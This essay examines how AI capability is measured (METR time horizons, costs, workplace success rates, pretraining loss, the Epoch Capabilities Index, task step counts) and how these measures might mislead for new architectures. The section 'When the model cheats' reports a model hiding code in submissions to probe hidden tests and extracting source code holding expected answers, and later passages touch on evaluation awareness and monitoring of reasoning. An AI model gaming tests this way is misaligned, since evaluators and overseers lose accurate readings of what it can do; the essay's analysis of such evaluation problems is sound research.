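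METR limits computation by counting tokens, which P doesn't have. There are many other things to count, but the same run can be long by one count and very short by another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes but made only two changes outside itself, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person.

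A time limit equal to the human time would rarely affect L, which would usually finish sooner than a person. Under the same limit, P would score zero on every task shorter than 40 hours, because it needs 40 hours of practice. But if P were allowed a simulator that ran a hundred times faster than real time, it could get that practice in 24 minutes, so the choice of tools can cancel the effect of a time limit.

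If P had to start afresh in each of METR's six runs, it would lose everything it had learned. L might benefit from the separate runs if evaluators counted a task as done when any run succeeded. If each run had an independent 30% chance of success, L would succeed at least once in 88% of cases. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because models like GPT-5 fail some tasks every time.

None of METR's scaffolds would work for P, so the evaluators would have to build something new. They would also have to replace the written instructions, which could change the task. If they turned a vague complaint about faulty software into a score that rises as the fault disappears, they would have done part of the diagnosis themselves.

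Giving L and P equal budgets wouldn't make the comparison fair either. L's developers paid for most of its learning before the test, and evaluators don't count that cost toward any task. P learns during the test, so every hour it spends learning counts against its budget.

### People on the clock

A rival definition of horizon gives people a fixed amount of time for each task instead of measuring how long they take to finish. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed it in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), two years before METR's chart appeared. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most mental tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and answer trivia questions, a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and give legal opinions, and a one-month AGI would have to supervise large projects and make scientific discoveries.

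Ngo's definition sets a time limit only for the human experts. He deliberately leaves open how much computation the AI gets, and in a reply to a reader he confirms that it may take any amount of time. He expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible part of the world's computing power. That seems a reasonable simplification for a general definition, but it gives an evaluator no limit on the AI's time or computation to apply.

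The same reader objected that someone who has spent weeks taking a strange machine apart can answer questions about it in a second, which no language model could do. Ngo replied that it is unfair to test the AI on the specific questions an expert has been studying, and that a fair comparison would count the whole month of research, making it a one-month task. Evaluators would need a similar rule for P's practice.

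METR's horizon and Ngo's can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. For example, a large set of design tasks might be graded from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 80, the grade people reach after 40 hours.

| Time allowed | People | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 hours | 80 | 60 | 80 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest |

If METR allowed each system 40 hours, P would pass half of these tasks and have a horizon of about 40 hours. L would pass none of them, so its horizon would be shorter. L does better by Ngo's definition with t set at 8 hours, because it scores above the people's 50 on every task. P does so on only half, and the definition requires "most". Unlike METR's measure, Ngo's gives credit for good but unfinished work.

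A third arrangement gives people and machines the same amount of time. At 8 hours, L is ahead of people and P has achieved nothing, but at 40 hours people are ahead of L.

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, scored people and AI agents on machine-learning research problems as their budgets grew. The agents did better at low budgets and the people at high ones, which is the pattern L follows in the table. The 8-hour pass mark that METR took from RE-Bench for the time horizon can't show the budget at which people overtake the agents.

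In July 2026 METR proposed measuring the crossing point as an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and the agent would make equal progress. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,400 of labour, for each 1% improvement. METR ran agents until they had spent more than $10,000 and put their expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was measurement noise, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant gains.

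In most of these runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on the agents' experiments, which a token limit would leave out. A limit on money covers both tokens and experiments, and it would also cover P. But the expenditure horizon assumes the curves have a particular shape. METR points out that they cross only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do, as the agents of 2024 to 2026 did. A more reliable version of P would start far behind people, overtake them and stay ahead. It would have no finite expenditure horizon, even though it would be useless to anyone who needed the work on the first day.

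### What an hour of work costs at the horizon

METR's headline figures show the best a model can do, regardless of cost. In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used one of METR's charts to estimate what that performance costs per hour of human work. He divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length.

| | Cheapest point | At or near the full horizon |
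|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | about $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Software engineer | $120 | $120 |

At $120 an hour, a two-hour task costs $240 whether GPT-5 or an engineer does it, but GPT-5 fails half the time. If each retry had the same chance of success, GPT-5 would cost $480 per success on average, but spending more on retries would not help with tasks it always fails.

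Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend therefore outpaces what is economical. He rightly cautions that METR estimated the costs for OpenAI's models based on the older o1, and that these estimates could be several times too high. Those are the expensive models in the comparison, so much of the apparent rise depends on them.

His method can also overstate the cost of typical work, because the chart relates a model's horizon to the spending limit per task rather than to its average spending. Suppose a model finishes most two-hour tasks for $5 each but needs up to $100 for some eight-hour tasks. Its successes on those long tasks raise the fitted curve, so its horizon might reach two hours only when the limit is $100. Dividing $100 by two hours gives $50 an hour, though a typical two-hour task costs $2.50 an hour.

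For a change of architecture, the chart's omission of cost matters more than what these particular models cost. If P reached a 40-hour horizon at a million dollars per task, it would appear level with a language model that did the same work for $50. A forecaster might conclude that P was about to replace engineers, even though almost nobody could afford to use it.

### When the model cheats

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

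The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is about 16 months of progress.

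None of the three rules shows what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures penalises the model for tasks it might have solved if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting them as successes gives it credit for skill at breaking the test. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It used OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

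This problem gets worse when the systems learn in different ways. When Sol used its submissions to learn about the hidden tests, METR called it cheating. P learns only by submitting attempts and watching the score, so METR's rule would forbid its only way of learning. If evaluators let both systems see their scores, L would probably improve too, and its earlier results would no longer be comparable. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, but P couldn't read the instructions.

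### Publishing results at every budget

Evaluators can plot performance against spending and publish the whole curve, as AISI recommends, instead of choosing a single budget. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test by checking whether more computation still lets a model complete harder tasks. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

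With curves for both people and machines, evaluators can calculate several human-based measures. METR (2026) lists a continuous version of the time horizon, the time a person would need to reach the same score as the AI. In the table of design tasks, L's grade of 60 falls between the grades people reach in 8 and 40 hours, so L would get credit for work that counts as a failure under METR's pass mark. Another measure divides the human cost of reaching a fixed score by the AI's cost. Unlike the expenditure horizon, it still works when the AI beats people at every budget.

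Cost is a serious obstacle. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks cost $40,000, and much larger budgets would multiply that. Human curves are even harder to obtain. For NanoGPT, METR had to rely on two interviews and a language model's rough estimates of how much work each improvement had taken. AISI hopes to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs, but a prediction method developed on language models might fail for P, because its results on the first day don't indicate what it can do after 40 hours.

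Measuring how scores change with budget requires a separate run for each budget, because the budget can affect how people and agents work. Someone with a week may spend the first day reading, but would work differently with only a day. Running each system once at the highest budget and recording its score along the way would cost less, but could miss this difference. For the same reason, METR recommends telling people and agents their budget and the scoring rule in advance, though it is unclear how much difference this makes.

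Money is also an imperfect unit for comparing L and P. The price of running L reflects years of investment in chips and software for language models. P might look expensive at first only because nobody had built hardware for it, and its curve would shift as prices fell.

Plotting a curve over budgets still leaves other decisions open, such as which tools and interface to allow. Testing every combination of five budgets, two sets of tools and two interfaces would require 20 versions of the test, increasing METR's thousand or so runs per model to about 20,000. Someone testing for danger can ignore most of these combinations, because the important result is what each system can do under the conditions that suit it best. P would then get its weeks of practice, and L would get its command line. Their horizons would show how long a task each could complete, but not which would finish sooner or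 more cheaply.

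## What a reading says about real work

People care about a 40-hour horizon because they expect a system that has one to do things like take over jobs or speed up AI research. The sixth premise of the argument for independence is that the same reading has the same practical consequences for every kind of system. METR's calculation doesn't guarantee this, so people have to learn from experience how systems with a given horizon perform at work.

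Employers rely on experience in the same way when they read a qualification. A nursing diploma is informative because hospitals have employed many nurses who hold it, and it would be less informative about someone trained in an entirely different way. With AI, nearly all the experience comes from a few years of using language models, and even their benchmark scores are only loosely connected to how well they do real work. Schoon (2026) reports in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* that some people said the model struggled in real use despite its impressive benchmark scores at launch, while Google stood by its performance.

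Dividing the benchmark horizon by the horizon at work expresses the gap as a discount. If a system has a 40-hour horizon on a benchmark but completes only half of the two-hour tasks people give it at work, its discount is 20. The sixth premise requires the discount to be about the same for every architecture.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

The most detailed workplace figures come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company estimated how often coding agents completed, without human help, the tasks its researchers delegated to them. The success rates below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

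| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon by METR's formula | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon by METR's formula | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons come from fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range of task lengths (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). OpenAI did not calculate them, and they are rough because each curve has only two points. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or about one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely moved, because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March.

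Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The gap is 54 points, whereas doubling the human time from one range to the next lowered success by 11 points in October. Task length may account for some of the gap, but a single horizon for "research" clearly obscures large differences between kinds of work.

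The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an earlier version of the method. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out probably made the agents look more capable, since open-ended work is both harder to judge and harder for agents to do. OpenAI described the human times as estimates but didn't say who or what had made them. It also counted tasks as successes even if people had intervened, as they had at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so some of these details may not apply to the newer figures.

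The rise from 23% to 46% could have happened without any improvement in the agents, since OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose that agents complete 70% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If researchers increase the routine share of what they delegate from 22% to 60%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% with the same agents. But OpenAI also noted in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks than before. If the tasks within each range were also becoming harder, the figures would understate the agents' progress.

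Agents with a low rate of unaided success can still be useful. An agent that needs one correction may save a researcher most of a day, even though it counts as a failure in a measure of unaided work. When OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". This fits METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that require judgment.

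### Google's and Anthropic's figures

Google has begun to publish similar internal data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The writer Ramez Naam used the data to estimate a horizon of about 9 minutes at 80% success. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI research and development has not significantly accelerated end to end. Some of the work is being automated, but people remain involved.

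Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work and OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks people chose to delegate.

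These figures bear on Rein's 2025 prediction that a horizon of about 40 hours might allow AI to speed up its own development. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. Google's conclusion, which seems to contradict METR's, concerns the whole research process, where slow steps such as waiting for computing power can cancel out faster programming. Google and Anthropic also have different models. Even with language models near the 40-hour mark, therefore, it takes a separate investigation to find out whether AI is speeding up its own development.

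### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. It compares OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons with those that benchmarks would predict for the same models. At 80% success, the predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the usual extrapolations suggest.

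Another of his comparisons uses the best model available from any company on 1 September. He puts its benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The 12 minutes is fairly close to the 16 minutes that METR's formula gives for October.

Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in these comparisons rather than measuring them. The estimates extend the past relationship between METR's horizons and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability number that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. Critics objected that the ECI might not be the right measure, and Naam replies in an addendum. An error in the conversion would change the gaps directly. If the estimated horizons were twice as long as METR would have measured, the gap of 33 would really be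 about 17.

The two sets of task times may also be based on different groups of people. METR times contractors who have never seen the code, while OpenAI's estimates may be based on researchers who work with the code every day. On METR's own five issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio held at OpenAI, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a contractor between 1 hour and 3.6 hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Five issues are too few to establish the ratio, and OpenAI's estimates may not be based on insiders. But a large part of the apparent discount could come from the choice of reference group rather than from weaknesses in the agents.

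A discount ought to include other differences, because they are real features of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas a researcher's request may leave out much of what an agent needs to know. A researcher can also step in after ten minutes if the agent is going wrong, even if it might have recovered by itself. Researchers' choices about what to delegate are harder to interpret. They may keep work they expect agents to fail at, which would make the discount look too small, or they may do the easiest jobs themselves because explaining them would take longer.

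### How a few failures shorten the 80% horizon

Naam's choice of an 80% success rate also makes the gap larger. Some tasks at work fail for reasons unrelated to their length, perhaps because the agent lacks permission to open a file or because the idea could not have worked. Naam's addendum also answers the objection that some tasks are impossible. The table adds a share of tasks that fail whatever their length to the earlier example of a system with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7.

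| Tasks that fail at any length | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 96 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 15% | 84 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 19% | 75 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 20% | 72 minutes | None |

If 19% of tasks fail in this way, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of about 19, while the 50% horizon loses less than half its length. That should matter to an employer who needs 80% reliability. But the factor of 19 would be a poor measure of how much harder real work is in general, because the system does as well as before on the other 81% of tasks.

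A stricter standard of success can have the same effect. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would not accept many of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, the collection of repairs to public software. The tests check whether the program behaves correctly in certain cases, but a maintainer may reject a working repair because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or would make the next change more difficult. If maintainers rejected a quarter of the passing solutions at every task length, the system in the table would have a 50% horizon of one hour instead of two. It would have no 80% horizon, since even on the shortest tasks they would accept only 75% of its work.

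Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an employer can hand over jobs of that length and expect them to be done. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are less certain. They reflect real workplace difficulties, but also an uncertain conversion and possibly a change in whose hours are counted. They also apply only at 80% success. At 50%, OpenAI's figures give a horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about a week on METR's newest tasks, so the gap would be closer to 18-fold. That figure, too, may compare the hours of different groups of people.

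### Programmers with and without AI

METR avoided some of these problems by measuring how AI affects people's working speed. In a trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real issues in open-source projects they knew well. The issues took about two hours each on average, and METR chose at random which ones the developers could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed that it had.

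These developers had a maintainer's knowledge of their code, so explaining the problem to the model and checking its answer left little time for AI to save. Someone looking only at the chart might have expected AI to save time on this kind of work, because the leading models of early 2025 had horizons of just under an hour on METR's tasks.

More recent models seem to speed developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers declined to join the follow-up study, or kept some tasks out of it, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. Suppose AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and make no difference to the rest. If the developer keeps the five that AI would speed up out of the trial, the measured effect is zero. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably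 larger than its raw data suggest.

Many developers now also run several agents at once. Each task may then take longer from start to finish even though the developer completes more tasks in a day, so time per task no longer measures productivity. METR has begun looking for other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

In about a year, the apparent effect of AI on experienced developers went from a slowdown to a speed-up. Nobody could have used METR's formula to calculate the horizon at which this would happen, because it depended on how well the developers knew their code, how much checking the output needed and how they organised their work around the agents. A future system with the same horizon could need much more or much less checking.

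### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that freelancers have already completed for pay. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in October 2025. Its 240 projects include animated videos, architectural plans and product designs, and the median project took a freelancer about 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. OpenAI's GDPval makes a similar comparison for office work.

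When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. METR's curve for GPT-5 predicts a success rate of about 21% on software tasks that take 11.5 hours. These scores are more than a year old and don't indicate how the models of late 2026 would perform, but they show that a horizon measured on one kind of work can be a very poor predictor of success on another. Many of the projects required an agent to produce and check images, video or three-dimensional models, which METR's tasks hardly involve. A new architecture with GPT-5's horizon on software but a much better ability to interpret and produce images might have scored many times higher on the index.

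### The discount for a new architecture

All these estimates of the gap between tests and real work are based on language models, and METR's tests leave out some of the abilities that determine the size of that gap. The tasks are self-contained, so a system gains nothing from remembering last month's work. They are also well specified, so it gains little from noticing that an instruction is ambiguous and asking what the person meant. Evaluators chose these conditions because they make the tests repeatable and let a program score them. But two systems that differ greatly in both abilities could get the same reading.

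A system that learns on the job could have a much smaller discount than a language model. In its first week at a company, it might do no better than a language model with the same benchmark horizon. After three months, it might know the code as well as a maintainer and complete tasks that the language model still fails because the requests leave out things everyone in the office knows. Its discount would fall without any change in its benchmark horizon.

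The discount could also be larger. The imaginary system P from the comparison of test conditions learns each task by trying it repeatedly and using its score to improve. A benchmark with automatic scoring can grade thousands of attempts a day, far more than a manager could grade drafts of a report. P might therefore match a language model on such a benchmark and be nearly useless in most offices. It would still be useful, or dangerous, where a computer can check the result, as is often possible in programming or in breaking into a network.

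A safety rule calibrated on language models could take effect too late or too early for a system with a different architecture. Suppose regulators decide that a system becomes dangerous when it can complete half of all eight-hour tasks in real conditions. If language models have a discount of 20, the regulators would set the limit at a benchmark horizon of 160 hours. A new system with a discount of 4 would reach the dangerous level at a benchmark horizon of 32 hours, but the rule would not take effect until the system could complete half of all 40-hour tasks in real conditions. For a system with a discount of 100, the rule would take effect when the system could complete half of real tasks lasting only about an hour and a half.

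Evaluators could estimate a new system's discount directly by testing it on real work alongside a language model. They would collect tasks before anyone knew which system would get them, have the same people estimate how long each task would take a human, and assign each task to one of the two systems at random. Judges who didn't know which system had done the work would then decide whether it was good enough to use. Random assignment would prevent people from giving each system only the tasks that suit it. Developers might also be more willing to take part than they were in METR's follow-up, because they would have help from AI on every task. The trial would have to last for months, though, since a short one would miss most of what a system can gain by learning on the job.

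## Scales that do not use people as the unit

Many of the problems with human time come from its dependence on people. Other scales avoid this dependence by using how well a system predicts text, how its results compare with those of other AI systems, how the tasks are built, or how much reward the system would earn across all possible environments. To replace human time, such a scale would have to apply to systems of any architecture, be practical to measure, and be meaningful to the people who act on it.

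### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, which developers call pretraining. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts unseen text before the reinforcement learning begins:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

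A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. With a probability of 0.5 its loss would be 0.69, and with 0.4 it would be 0.92. Developers also call this loss log-perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers use loss as a shared measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor, so people should track progress in prediction. It also gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" and not cross them until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written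 reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. By the formula above, a model with that loss gives the right token a typical probability of about one half.

OpenAI is close to that level. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model from November has 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the debate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits a trend to the published figures and estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.7 in two and a half months at the newer rate and in about 17 months at the older one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that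 OpenAI measured all the models on a small sample of its own code, and that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve comes from the measurement.

Loss has advantages over a benchmark. It summarises many abilities in one number, it doesn't run out of hard questions, and developers can measure it before the riskier reinforcement learning starts. It might also be an early sign of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to any particular danger, they don't reflect later training, and nobody knows how low they can go.

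### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the losses of his company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss barely changes when reinforcement learning makes a model much more capable. He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

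| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of o3's lead over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

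Kaplan also points out that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse. Customers pay for a good assistant, not a low loss, so a company could change how it ends pretraining, report a higher loss and give up almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that does its work without ever using the letter Z. If it gave Z a probability of zero, its loss on ordinary English would be infinite. Auditors would notice that immediately, but they might miss subtler tricks.

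Finally, Kaplan expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic scored four of its models for misaligned behaviour (lower is better), and the scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. According to 机器之心, Kaplan cautions that this is preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested. In support of Pachocki's side, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too.

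Current laws use training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run, which is an even weaker guide. California and New York place their obligations on models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, including some that were the most capable available. Compute applies to almost any trained system, whatever its architecture. But a new architecture is attractive because it might achieve more with less compute, which would make the old threshold too high.

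### Why loss and capability moved apart

If loss measured capability, its break in early 2026 should appear in other measures too, but it doesn't appear in the ECI or in METR's own capability index (MCI), whose construction Kinniment and colleagues describe in an appendix to their November post. METR researchers suggested a reason in a research note on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as long reasoning before an answer. Both indices let models use as many tokens as they need, so unlike loss, they reflect this skill.

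Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. Until 2025, 12 of the points come from better use of tokens and 3 from better prediction. In 2026 the proportions reverse, so prediction contributes four times as much as before, but the index still rises by 15 points. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of nearly three years that produced the first reasoning models. METR presents the idea only as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

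All these models belong to one paradigm, yet a change in training was enough to break the link between loss and capability. A change of architecture could easily break it too.

### Systems that have no comparable loss

We can't always compare the losses of even two language models directly, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the average losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments are easy. The companies would also have to use the same test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could provide.

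Adjustments are harder when the model has a different training objective. A text diffusion model starts with a scrambled passage and refines all of it at once, so it has no natural probability for "the next token". Larsen and colleagues mention models that learn to predict several tokens together or fill in hidden words, and they think it could be unclear whether a company that switched to such an objective was evading a limit.

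Systems less like language models have no pretraining loss. The Go program KataGo doesn't predict text, and neither does P, the imaginary system that learns each task by practice. A limit on pretraining loss would not apply to P even if it became able to do a month's work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines many benchmarks by comparing AI systems with one another. Its formula resembles the one Nguyen and Fithian use for individual tasks:

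score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. Each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty, and each model has a single capability value. A program finds the values that best match all the known results. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on it, one with 170 should score 88%, and one with 130 should score 12%. Epoch AI fixes the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

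The ECI can compare a model tested only on old benchmarks with one tested only on new benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both. Nguyen and Fithian observe that the ECI can combine so many benchmarks because it has no outside unit such as human time, but that this also makes the result harder to interpret.

The formula isn't specific to language models, but the difficulties come from language models' results, and each system gets only one capability value. Suppose a programming benchmark and a maze benchmark both have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and a new kind of system scores 5% on programming and 95% on mazes. Its programming score implies a capability of 121, and its maze score implies 179. The best single value is 150, which predicts 50% on both benchmarks and is off by 45 percentage points on each. If evaluators added nine more programming benchmarks of the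 same difficulty and the system scored 5% on those too, its estimated capability would drop to about 131, although the system had not changed.

Language models already show a mild version of this problem. Epoch AI used similar methods to build two smaller indices, one from mathematics tests and one from WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems. Progress sped up on the mathematics index but not on the WeirdML one. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike recent reinforcement learning. However, it had only a year of earlier data for comparison.

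A system that shares few benchmarks with the others is also hard to place. If it has taken only one of them, scoring 99% rather than 98% raises its estimated capability by 7 points at the slope used above. That is about the same as the 6.9-point lead of Anthropic's strongest internal model over Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's own index. Having few shared results can also affect the whole scale. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but most of the models come from Epoch's public data and most of the benchmarks are internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group, so few results connect the two that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

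Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian version of the model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). This helps when a system has few results, but it helps less when the system has an unusual profile, because the formula still assumes that one capability is enough to describe a system. Evaluators would have to look at the errors on individual benchmarks to discover that this assumption had failed.

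### Counting the steps in a task

Another way to avoid timing people is to measure the task itself. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark called HORIZON, defining a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes 8 actions, from searching and filtering by price to checking out. The task's horizon is still 8 if an agent repeats a failed step until it has taken 50 actions.

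Wang and colleagues got these numbers from expert demonstrations, from programs that solve the task perfectly, or from a formal description of it. They also counted nested decisions, so a plan with several branches counted as deeper than a simple sequence. To see how length affects success, they lengthened tasks by inserting steps that an agent can't skip or by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot tasks.

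Tasks with the same number of steps were not equally difficult in every domain. Web agents could remain reliable at lengths where robot control had already failed. An agent that reliably moved one coloured cube might fail completely when the task needed three such moves in a row. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single definition of a long task suits every domain. Human time has the same weakness, so counting steps instead doesn't make different kinds of work comparable.

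The number of actions depends on what evaluators treat as one action. Renaming a thousand files takes one command for an agent with a command line and thousands of clicks for one with a mouse. To compare two architectures, evaluators would have to give both the same set of actions, which may suit one better than the other. ARC-AGI-3 gives every system the same few buttons, but most real jobs do not offer such an obvious choice.

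The minimum number of actions also leaves out the search for the answer, which may be most of the difficulty. An ideal agent already knows what to do, so it opens a combination lock on the first attempt and answers a hard mathematics question in one line. Human time includes at least some of the search, because people have to work out what to do while they are being timed.

### Rating what a task demands

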